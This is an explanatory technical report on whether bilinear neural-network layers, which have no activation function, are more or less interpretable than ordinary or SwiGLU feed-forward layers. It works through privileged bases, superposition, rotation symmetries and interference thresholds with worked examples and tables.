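# Whether bilinear layers are less or more interpretable without a privileged hidden basis

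## Gated layers, hidden units and the disagreement about them

A bilinear layer is a neural-network layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input coordinate by coordinate and applies no other nonlinearity. It is a kind of gated linear unit, which many current language models use, and differs from the most common kinds only in having no activation function, a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, disagree about whether this omission makes the layer easier to understand. Some think it does, because the layer becomes a quadratic function whose coefficients follow directly from the weights. Others think it doesn't, because the activation function is what gave individual hidden units a chance of being meaningful.

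### The feed-forward layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this sum as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the feed-forward output of block i. According to Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, about two thirds of a transformer's parameters are in the feed-forward layers.

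A feed-forward layer takes the token's current vector x and projects it into a hidden vector, which is usually longer. A last matrix, the down-projection P, maps the hidden vector back to the size of the residual stream. Each coordinate of the hidden vector is a hidden unit, or neuron. Since P is linear, the output is a sum in which each hidden unit contributes its value times its own column of P. A hidden unit therefore has an input side, the weights that determine when its value is large, and an output side, the direction it adds to the residual stream. In a gated layer the input side has two parts, so *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) defines a neuron by three vectors: one row from each of the two input matrices and one column of the down-projection.

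### Four layers side by side

The ordinary layer has one input matrix W and computes P σ(Wx), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. A gated linear unit (GLU) has a second input matrix V. It computes Wx and Vx, passes Vx through an activation function, and multiplies the two vectors element by element, an operation written ⊙. In this notation W is the value matrix and V the gate, since Vx controls how much of Wx gets through. The original GLU puts the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), on the gate. SwiGLU uses the Swish function instead:

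Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz).

Swish is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. With β = 1, the usual choice, it dips slightly below zero in between. The bilinear layer applies no activation function to the gate.

An example shows the difference. The input is x = (2, 1), and one hidden unit has row w = (1, 1) in W and row v = (2, −2) in V, so w·x = 3 and v·x = 2. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for −x, where the products are −3 and −2.

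| Layer | Formula | One hidden unit | Value at (2, 1) | Value at (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ReLU | P σ(Wx) | max(0, w·x) | 3 | 0 |
| GLU | P((Wx) ⊙ sigmoid(Vx)) | (w·x) · sigmoid(v·x) | 2.64 | −0.36 |
| SwiGLU | P((Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx)) | (w·x) · Swish₁(v·x) | 5.28 | 0.72 |
| Bilinear | P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | (w·x)(v·x) | 6 | 6 |

For SwiGLU, sigmoid(2) is about 0.881, so Swish₁(2) is about 1.76, and multiplying by 3 gives 5.28. The bilinear unit has no sigmoid and expands to (x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ − 2x₂) = 2x₁² − 2x₂², a polynomial whose two coefficients are the same for every input. Squares do not change when the input changes sign, so in the last column the bilinear unit still gives 6, while the SwiGLU unit falls from 5.28 to 0.72. No finite list of polynomial coefficients describes the SwiGLU unit exactly, because the sigmoid is not a polynomial.

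*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) credits Yann Dauphin and colleagues with introducing gated linear units in 2016. It notes that they also suggested omitting the activation, and that they attributed the resulting bilinear layer to 2007 work by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. (In Shazeer's formulas W carries the activation function, whereas here V does, as in most of the interpretability papers.) Shazeer tested the variants as replacements for the ordinary feed-forward layer. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so he cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. The gated variants, including the bilinear one, did better than the ordinary layers, and SwiGLU did better than the bilinear layer, but Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

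### Neurons, features and superposition

The habit of looking at single neurons comes from work on image classifiers. A series of articles in the journal Distill explored what researchers would find if they went through InceptionV1, a classic vision model with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. The introductory essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), describes neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Images optimised to excite such a neuron show curves, and natural images that excite it strongly contain curves at the expected angle. When those images are rotated, the neuron stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts to respond. The researchers also traced the weights from earlier line and curve detectors into the neuron and recognised a procedure for detecting curves. Weights they set by hand largely reproduced the neuron's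 behaviour.

More generally, units of this sort are desirable because a network's input space is far too large for anyone to learn its behaviour case by case. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the problem with reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the engineer divides the memory into variables and works out what each one stands for. A network's activations correspond to the program's memory, so someone has to divide them into pieces that make sense separately. Neurons are the obvious candidates.

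The approach has also had some success in language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists earlier findings of neurons that detect particular tokens or short word sequences, neurons that regulate the model's confidence, and small sets of neurons that carry out arithmetic heuristics, such as checking whether a number is in a given range. But many neurons don't fit any single description, and the rest of this report uses the terms researchers developed to deal with them.

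A *feature* is a direction in activation space that appears to represent one property of the input. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any of them. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a combination of many neurons.

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons also make weights hard to interpret, since a connection between two neurons that each respond to five properties could represent any of 25 relations.

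A model uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. In one toy model of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The features interfere, because when one is present its neighbours also appear weakly present, but this does little harm when features are rarely present together. Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

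A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small model that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction is one feature. The dictionary depends on the autoencoder's training data, and the sum only approximates the original vector.

### Two views of the missing activation function

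Superposition led Sharkey to propose bilinear layers for interpretability. If the number of features a network can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons, as some researchers have conjectured, nobody will ever finish listing them. One might still understand how a layer constructs its features from simpler parts, just as one can understand a program by reading its code without listing every possible run. Sharkey thinks this is hopeless for an ordinary layer. The activation function in effect multiplies each coordinate of Wx by a factor σ(Wx)ᵢ/(Wx)ᵢ, and in general the only way to find that factor is to run the nonlinear step one is trying to explain. In a bilinear layer the corresponding factor is (Vx)ᵢ, a linear function of the input. If the input is a sum of several features, the output is then a sum of contributions from pairs of features, including each feature paired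 with itself, and one can study the pairs separately. Sharkey's note offers mathematics and suggestions, and he leaves the question of whether the pairs are intelligible to experiment.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, took up the proposal and named the obstacle more directly. Ordinary layers, they write, have two defects for this purpose: the activation function creates complicated interactions among input features, and it makes the neurons a *privileged basis*, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture singles out. The privilege is a defect because it prevents a change to another basis, in particular to a basis of features. Suppose, for example, that two ReLU neurons have the values 1 and −1 before the activation function. After it they have the values 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Adding them first would give 0, and ReLU of 0 is 0. So one cannot replace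 the two neurons by their sum and apply the same rule. The difficulty does not arise in this form for two bilinear units, because their sum is again a quadratic polynomial in x, whose coefficients are the sums of the units' coefficients.

An interpreter who works this way studies the function from input features to output features, and has little need of the hidden units, which are only one way of writing that function down. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) contrast this approach with the prevailing methods based on learned dictionaries, which they say describe which features are present but not how the layer forms them. Others have since extended the approach to whole models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) covers transformers whose attention layers also consist of products of linear functions.

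The opposing view agrees that activation functions privilege a basis but counts this as an advantage. Olah compares activation functions to a processor whose instructions act on bytes. Such a processor encourages programmers to keep related information in the same byte instead of scattering it through memory, and an activation function likewise encourages a network to align features with neurons. Where features do align, the reverse engineer finds the variables already separated. Elhage and colleagues go further, arguing that it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable only in a privileged basis, because in any other basis the axes are no different from other directions and there is no reason to look at them first. They treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for interpretable neurons, not a guarantee, since superposition may still make neurons hard to interpret.

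These texts don't argue against bilinear layers, but the objection follows if one adds the premise that a layer without an activation function has no privileged hidden basis. Nothing would then encourage features to line up with the hidden units, and an interpreter who inspected the units one by one would be looking at arbitrary axes. The premise needs care, because a bilinear layer also multiplies Wx and Vx coordinate by coordinate. Recent work on language models with ordinary gated layers supports the objection. Arora and colleagues found that they could account for a model's behaviour with far fewer units when they used the hidden activations than when they used the layer's outputs. They suggest this is because the elementwise nonlinearity privileges the hidden coordinates but not the output coordinates.

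The two sides partly agree. Neither denies that many neurons are polysemantic, and Olah allows an exception to the need for good variables. In some special cases, such as transformers that contain only attention layers, linearity lets one describe the network's operations in terms of its inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables. Sharkey in effect claims that bilinear layers extend this exception to feed-forward layers. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person can use a quadratic description of the layer without meaningful hidden units. Someone must still choose the directions in which to describe a linear map, and Sharkey concedes that this choice will always be somewhat arbitrary.

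### The layers of current models

Few of the models that people want to understand have bilinear layers. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use a similar gate with GELU in place of Swish, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). Like a bilinear layer, the gated layers in these models multiply two linear functions of the input, but one of the two first passes through an activation function.

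That step breaks the symmetry between the two factors, as Breslow (2026) points out in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*. In the example above, exchanging w and v leaves the bilinear unit at 6 but moves the SwiGLU unit from 5.28 to 5.72. Doubling w and halving v also leaves the bilinear unit at 6 but lowers the SwiGLU unit from 5.28 to 4.39. The step may matter less, however, where a unit is most active. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat the neurons of gated Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as approximately bilinear at high activations. They also find that a neuron's strongest activations are often about one thing, while its wider range of activations mixes several.

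A SwiGLU layer may thus have the advantages of both sides, or of neither. Its activation function may privilege its hidden units enough to make them worth interpreting individually, and its product structure may make it similar enough to a bilinear layer that its weights can be read as a quadratic function. Whether either holds well enough to be useful cannot be determined from the formulas alone and has to be tested on trained models.

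## What a privileged basis is and whether a bilinear layer has one

The objection to bilinear layers depends on the assumption that, without an activation function, the hidden units are arbitrary axes. This assumption is hard to assess because researchers use "privileged basis" for three different properties, and a layer can have one of them without the others.

### Three meanings of the term

A basis has *computational privilege* when rotating its axes changes the function the network computes and no adjustment of the later weights restores it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a case that lacks it, the word embedding, which is the vector a model assigns to a word before any further processing. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that act on the embeddings by M⁻¹, the model computes the same function even though every coordinate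 now holds something different. The original coordinates therefore had no special role in the computation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) makes the same point with two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any rotation O, the weights OW₁ and W₂O⁻¹ give the same f, so a single neuron between the layers could represent anything.

Testing a feed-forward layer for a privileged basis by rotation depends on where the rotation is applied. Rotating the finished hidden vector, just before P, is uninformative because P can always undo the rotation, even in a ReLU layer. The informative test rotates the projections Wx and Vx, before the elementwise step.

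*Learned alignment* is whether features line up with the axes after training. Elhage and colleagues say privileged axes may encourage this but don't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) also separates privilege from alignment. An activation function or other function creates the privileged directions, and a separate measurement determines whether trained activations cluster near those directions, away from them, or neither.

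A basis has *descriptive privilege* if the layer has a manageable exact description in that basis and in no other. This kind of privilege concerns the analyst. Pearce and colleagues use this sense when they object, in their first paper on bilinear layers, that ordinary neurons rule out a change to a basis of features. They cite Elhage and colleagues and Brown and colleagues for this, although those two works are about what a network computes and learns, not about which descriptions of it are available.

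### Rotating the hidden units

Elhage and colleagues give the activation function as an example of something that makes axes special, but their definition doesn't require one. Axes are special when an operation treats each coordinate separately. A nonlinear function that doesn't do so may leave the axes arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a radial activation, which changes the hidden vector's length but not its direction. A layer with this activation computes the same function after any rotation of its hidden space.

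The elementwise product treats coordinates separately, multiplying the first coordinate of Wx by the first coordinate of Vx, the second by the second, and so on. For two vectors a and b and a rotation R, (Ra) ⊙ (Rb) therefore generally differs from R(a ⊙ b). Sharkey is right that a linear map implies no privileged basis, but this applies to Wx and Vx taken alone, not to their elementwise product.

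The smallest example has two inputs and two hidden units, with W, V and P all equal to the identity matrix. Its outputs are x₁² and x₂². Now rotate W and V by 45°. The hidden units become (x₁ − x₂)²/2 and (x₁ + x₂)²/2. Suppose a new P adds them with weights a and b. The result is

(a + b)/2 · (x₁² + x₂²) + (b − a) · x₁x₂,

in which x₁² and x₂² always have the same coefficient. No choice of a and b gives x₁² alone, so the rotation has changed what the layer can output, and the two hidden axes have computational privilege.

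If P is instead the single row [1 1], the hidden basis is no longer privileged. The output is then x₁² + x₂², the squared length of x, which rotation does not change. A ReLU layer that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) cannot be rotated in the same way, even with new output weights a and b. Matching the original output at (1, 1) requires b = √2, and matching it at (1, 0) then requires a = 0. With these weights, the output at (1, −1) is 0 instead of 1.

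| Layer, with W = V = I | Hidden units after a 45° rotation | Can a new P recover the first original unit? | Can it recover the sum of both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU | max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) and max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) | No | No |
| Bilinear | (x₁ − x₂)²/2 and (x₁ + x₂)²/2 | No | Yes |

When a bilinear layer has one output and P adds the hidden units with equal weights, the output is the dot product of Wx and Vx, which stays the same if both vectors are rotated together. If the weights are unequal, we can multiply each row of W by the corresponding weight in P and replace that weight with 1, without changing the output. The hidden basis of a bilinear layer with only one output is therefore never computationally privileged.

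With several outputs, the same trick needs one rescaling that works for all of them, so it applies only to units whose columns in P are parallel. Suppose the hidden units are x₁², x₂² and x₃², and the outputs are x₁² + x₂² and x₃². We can rotate the first two units into each other without changing the outputs, but we can't rotate either of them into the third. Breslow describes a generalised gated layer that has groups of units like the first two by design, because it sums several products before applying a shared output vector. In an ordinary bilinear layer with hundreds of outputs, there is no reason to expect training to make two columns exactly parallel.

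A count for a layer of moderate size supports this. With 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, a quadratic function of the input has 131,328 coefficients. After a random rotation of W and V, a new P has only 2,048 weights per output to match them, so it is unlikely to succeed. Bilinear hidden units therefore have computational privilege in practice, because many outputs read the same units in different proportions. Someone who studies a single output direction can ignore this privilege.

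Brown and colleagues tested the effect of such a rotation on a small convolutional image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones, then repeated the procedure layer by layer. Even after retraining, accuracy fell substantially, by about as much as when they replaced the frozen layers with random, untrained ones, and the damage was worse deeper in the network. The network had activation functions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a bilinear layer's products, but it shows that later layers may be unable to compensate for a bad basis even when training can adjust all their weights.

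### Changes that leave the function alone

Although a bilinear layer generally does not tolerate rotation, it has other symmetries whatever its weights are. Write w and v for a unit's rows in W and V, and p for its column in P. The following changes never affect the output:

- Permutation: reorder the units, moving w, v and p together.
- Rescaling: multiply w by any nonzero number a and v by any nonzero number b, and divide p by ab.
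- Paired sign flips: reverse the signs of any two of w, v and p. This is rescaling with a or b, or both, equal to −1.
- Exchange: swap w and v, in one unit or in several.

Permuting the hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the output of any feed-forward layer of this kind unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), which uses these symmetries to combine the weights of separately trained models, adds that in every gated layer the value can be rescaled and the factor cancelled in the down-projection. Only in the bilinear layer can the gate and value also be exchanged. Breslow derives this from the requirement that σ(a)b equal σ(b)a for all a and b. Dividing by ab shows that σ(z)/z must be constant, so apart from degenerate cases the gate must be linear. Multiplying the gate's input by a factor and dividing the value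 by the same factor changes the output of a SwiGLU unit, but not that of a unit with a ReLU gate if the factor is positive.

These symmetries are mostly harmless for describing individual units. A unit still multiplies the same two readings of the input and writes along the same line in the output space. However, calling w the value and v the gate becomes an arbitrary choice, and the sign of a unit's activation carries no information by itself, since flipping the signs of both w and p reverses it without changing the unit's output.

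Particular layers may have further freedom, as does the example with outputs x₁² and x₂². For any number t, we can replace its first unit with (x₁ + t·x₂)(x₁ − t·x₂), which equals x₁² − t²x₂², and keep x₂² as the second. Adding t² times the second unit to the first gives back x₁², so the outputs are unchanged. The gate and value have changed in different ways, which a common rotation does not allow. With t = 1, the new first unit is positive when x₁ is larger than x₂ in absolute value, whereas the original ignored x₂. Describing the two layers unit by unit would therefore give different accounts of the same function. This freedom is unavoidable in two dimensions because the layer has twelve weights, rescaling accounts for four of them, and the remaining eight determine only six output coefficients.

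These arguments don't establish whether a layer of realistic size has such alternatives. The best-known tool is Kruskal's theorem on three-way arrays, which applies to sums of terms that each combine three vectors, here p, w and v. It guarantees that the terms are unique, up to order and scale, if the k-ranks of the three sets of vectors add up to at least 2m + 2 for m units. (The k-rank is the largest k for which every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent.) With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the sum is at most 1,536, far below the required 4,098. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this failure doesn't prove that other decompositions exist. Meeting the condition wouldn't prove uniqueness for the layer either, because x enters the layer twice and the function therefore fixes only the symmetrised array, in which the order of the two input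 positions makes no difference. The two-dimensional example meets the condition exactly, with 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and still has a whole family of decompositions. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove uniqueness for related layers that raise a single projection to a power. For squares, their theorem guarantees uniqueness for almost all weights if the hidden layer is no wider than the input and there are at least two outputs. Their condition would require a power above 7 at the widths just given, though they note that it is not the best possible condition. Their theorem doesn't cover products of two different projections. Splitting each product into a difference of two squares doesn't help, because the two squares then have opposite columns in P, a special case that a theorem about almost all weights may exclude. The parameter count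 is at least encouraging, because the layer has only about 3.1 million effective weights for about 67 million coefficients. Nothing in the count forces a continuous family of alternatives, but it doesn't rule one out.

### What training does with the axes

Computational privilege may lead training to align features with the hidden units, but training can also favour axes without this privilege, as it does in the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps, so in theory one could rotate the stream and compensate in the weights. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If training favoured no axes, a large feature should instead spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each.

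In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 had extreme values in a typical layer. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each token's vector, which grows when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Random axes should give a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. The model's vectors had far higher values, which dropped to almost exactly 3 in a randomly rotated basis.

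They then removed the possible causes one at a time. The model's normalisation step depends slightly on the choice of axes, so they substituted a version that does not, and the extreme coordinates remained. Next they rotated the entire stream of the modified model after training and adjusted the weights to compensate. The loss stayed at about 3.02, changing far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. The axes therefore had no special role in the model's computation, even though training had favoured them.

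The researchers also inserted fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers before training. The models learned as well as before, and the kurtosis of the stream fell to 3. When all layers shared a single rotation, however, the extreme coordinates reappeared in the rotated basis where the layers computed. The researchers mainly suspect that Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training, causes these extreme coordinates, though they do not claim to have proved it. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

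If the suspicion is right, a bilinear layer would have two possible sources of alignment, the product and the optimiser, since Adam would treat the entries of W, V and P in the same way. But extreme values on an axis don't establish that it represents an interpretable feature, and Elhage and colleagues set aside what their outliers represent.

Another way to look for alignment is to train two networks from different random starting points and check whether their neurons match. Brown and colleagues found the best pairing of neurons between two such networks and measured how strongly the paired neurons were correlated. The correlation was far from perfect and stayed nearly constant as they widened the networks by up to 32 times. Except in the narrowest networks, neurons matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. They conclude that a network needs a suitable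 basis but that many bases are suitable.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of convolutional networks with different starting points, architectures and training images align more than chance would predict. The two results are compatible, because neurons may match better across networks than arbitrary directions do and still be far from identical. Together they give some support to the idea that training privileges certain axes, but little to the idea that each axis holds a feature that any network would learn.

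These experiments used convolutional networks and a standard transformer, so whether training aligns features with bilinear hidden units remains an empirical question. The kurtosis test can't answer it unchanged, because even an untrained bilinear layer would appear to have aligned features. If W and V contain independent random numbers from a normal distribution, then for a given input each hidden unit is the product of two independent normal variables, which has a kurtosis of 9 instead of 3. A fair test would compare the trained layer with a random one and check whether individual units respond to anything recognisable.

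### Changing the basis of the description

Bilinear layers differ most clearly from ordinary ones in descriptive privilege. The sum of two bilinear units is still quadratic, but it is usually not another bilinear unit. For example, x₁² + x₂² cannot be written as a single product (w·x)(v·x). With two inputs, such a product is zero along at least one whole line, because it is zero wherever either factor is, while x₁² + x₂² is zero only at the origin. An analyst who combines units therefore has to work with the larger class of quadratic functions instead of single products.

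That is a small loss, because a quadratic function can be described exactly in any coordinates by a table of coefficients, called its interaction matrix. Pearce and colleagues usually multiply P into the bilinear tensor as well, so that the coefficients refer only to inputs and outputs. A sum of ReLU neurons generally has no comparably simple description that leaves out the neurons. So even when a bilinear layer's hidden basis is computationally privileged, meaning that rotating the units would change the function, it is not descriptively privileged, because we can write the function down without mentioning the units.

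The common premise that bilinear hidden units are unprivileged is thus correct about description but wrong about computation in layers with many outputs. The units meet the minimal condition that Elhage and colleagues set for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. But the objection to bilinear layers depends on learned alignment, which does not follow from either property. To support the objection, a critic has to show that an activation function encourages alignment in a way that an elementwise product does not, for instance by setting a threshold below which a unit is inactive.

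## The argument that bilinear layers are harder to interpret

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the view that bilinear layers in particular are harder to interpret. Sharkey comes closest when he grants that the choice of directions in such a layer is somewhat arbitrary, and he recommends the layers all the same. But there are general claims about activation functions and neurons from which one can assemble the following argument:

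1. Individual hidden units are useful objects of study only where the architecture gives features a reason to line up with them.
2. A bilinear layer gives features no such reason, or a weaker one than an activation function gives.
3. A bilinear layer offers no other set of units that is equally cheap to find.
4. So anyone who studies a bilinear layer loses something that an ordinary layer provides.

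A bilinear layer with many outputs does single out its hidden axes, so premise 2 has to be about training. The claim is then that an activation function makes features line up with the hidden units during training, and that a product without one does so less or not at all.

### Whether privilege makes neurons meaningful

Many researchers accept something like premise 1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves it for values immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity, and excludes the outputs of linear maps, such as the residual stream. A bilinear hidden unit is a borderline case under this definition because it has no activation function but isn't the output of a linear map either.

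Neurons are also a practical place to start. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), coordinates after the nonlinearity are more likely to be independently meaningful than others, and the architecture already supplies a finite list of them. Researchers can even automate the inspection. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what activates the neurons of the smaller GPT-2. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), this work shows both the potential and the limits of the approach.

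However, a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that individual neurons are interpretable. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier with ReLU activations. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The *Primer* also describes a comparison of GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, in which only 1–5% of neurons responded to the same inputs across models.

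Premise 1 therefore gives at best a necessary condition, and perhaps not even that, since training makes some axes of the residual stream special even though nothing in the architecture distinguishes them. This weakens the argument without refuting it, because a bilinear layer could lose less by lacking a privileged basis.

### What a threshold does to interference

The most promising support for premise 2 is that many activation functions apply a threshold. A ReLU unit with a negative bias outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds the size of the bias, which removes small errors caused by overlapping features.

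Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define such errors precisely. Suppose each feature is absent (0) or present (1). A layer represents the features linearly with interference ε if, for each feature, some fixed direction gives a reading that is always within ε of the true value. The reading for an absent feature can be anywhere between −ε and ε, and a ReLU with bias −ε sets all these readings to exactly zero. Proofs about superposition rely on this step. For example, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that the incorrect entries in a vector are at most a small ε, then uses the ReLU to remove them.

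The unit max(0, z − 0.2) maps an interference of 0.1 to 0 and a full reading of 1 to 0.8. A bilinear unit instead multiplies the interference by a second reading. If that reading is also 0.1, the product is 0.01, so the unit does suppress interference when both readings are small. If the second reading is 1, the interference stays at 0.1, and if it is 5, the interference grows to 0.5.

A ReLU's threshold removes small input errors only if the inputs that should give 0 fall below it by some margin. Hänni and colleagues use max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to compute the logical AND of two features, which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. For exact zeros and ones, the product x₁x₂ gives the same answers. If only the first feature is present and each reading is 0.1 too high, the readings are 1.1 and 0.1. The ReLU unit then gives 0.2 and the product gives 0.11, which is closer to the correct value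 of 0. The unit max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) also computes AND but has a margin, and it gives exactly 0 for these readings. However, when both features are present and both readings are 1.1, this unit gives 1.4, which is further from the correct value of 1 than the product's 1.21.

Negative interference is harder for a bilinear unit to suppress. In Elhage and colleagues' example of five features arranged in a pentagon, a unit that reads along the direction of feature A receives z = 1 when A is present, 0.31 when one of A's two neighbours is present, and −0.81 when one of the two farther features is present. The table compares three units, each scaled to give 1 for A: a ReLU unit with a negative bias, a bilinear unit that squares the reading, and a bilinear unit with a bias in each factor.

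| Features present | Reading z | max(0, z − 0.31)/0.69 | z² | (z − 0.31)(z + 0.81)/1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One neighbour | 0.31 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One distant feature | −0.81 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| One neighbour at half strength | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Both neighbours | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Squaring turns the reading of −0.81 into 0.65, so the unit responds strongly to a feature that points away from A. Multiplying two different readings does somewhat better, but without biases no pair brings the worst interference from a single feature below about 0.45. With biases, the bilinear unit removes the interference from all four other features at full strength, but it fails to do so at half strength and gives −0.20 when no feature is present. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it can be zero only at particular readings, not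 over a whole range of them as a ReLU is. The ReLU's threshold is less effective in the last row, where both neighbours are present. Their interference adds up, and the ReLU unit lets more of it through than either product does.

So products can't fully replace thresholds. It is less clear whether thresholds help the interpreter, because they also make superposition easier. Sharkey notes that activation functions remove small interference, which lets layers hold features in superposition without increasing the loss. Hänni and colleagues give a construction in which this happens. To compute the AND of every pair among m features, the simple method uses one neuron per pair, m(m − 1)/2 in all, and every neuron has one meaning. Another method needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that the neuron responds only when at least two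 features in its subset are present. To read off the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both features.

If few features are present at a time, the second method needs a number of neurons that grows only like a power of the logarithm of m, but each neuron responds to many unrelated pairs. The construction shows that a ReLU layer can work this way, not that training produces such a layer. However, Hänni and colleagues also prove that sufficiently wide random layers represent all the pairs, and they take this as some evidence that real networks do something similar. A critic who cites thresholds in support of premise 2 has to show that thresholds align features with neurons more than they encourage features to share neurons. Sharkey suggests an experiment on a related question but didn't run it. It would restrict the size of one of the two projections during training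 to control how much superposition a bilinear layer can use.

### Silent units and signed units

A threshold can also keep most units at zero, and an interpreter can ignore those units for that input. If a unit's reading follows a standard normal distribution, a ReLU outputs zero half the time without a bias and about 98% of the time with a bias of −2. A bilinear unit is exactly zero only if one of its two readings is exactly zero, which almost never happens. But its output is often small. The product of two independent standard normal readings has an absolute value below 0.1 about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a single reading. An interpreter can therefore leave out many bilinear units too, but has to choose a cutoff and accept some error. The same is true of GELU and Swish units, which are also rarely exactly zero.

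Silence might also affect which neurons acquire a meaning. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) notes that the signs of K neurons divide their space into 2ᴷ regions. With two neurons, ReLU leaves one of the four regions unchanged, collapses another to the origin, and moves the other two onto the axes, where only one neuron is active. The authors hypothesised that neurons that are often active while others are silent are more interpretable. They found that the more a neuron was active together with the rest of the population, the lower it tended to score on their index of interpretability. This gives premise 2 some support, since a bilinear unit is almost never the only one active, strictly speaking. But a correlation in image models doesn't establish that thresholds cause the difference, or that units close to zero would work less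 well than silent ones.

Bilinear units are also difficult to interpret because a unit's value stays the same when both of its readings change sign. Suppose one reading is positive for French text and negative for English, and the other is positive for verbs and negative for nouns. The unit is then positive for French verbs and English nouns, and negative for French nouns and English verbs. Someone who collected the texts with the highest activations would find two unrelated groups and call the unit polysemantic, although both readings are simple. Pearce and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in a bilinear classifier of handwritten digits, where the positive and negative parts of one direction for the digit 1 seemed to represent strokes with different slopes.

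This difficulty is easier to handle than real polysemanticity, because the interpreter can look at the two readings separately and sort the examples by sign. It also arises only if the data contain both combinations. A reading that corresponds to a feature that is either present or absent is rarely strongly negative except through interference.

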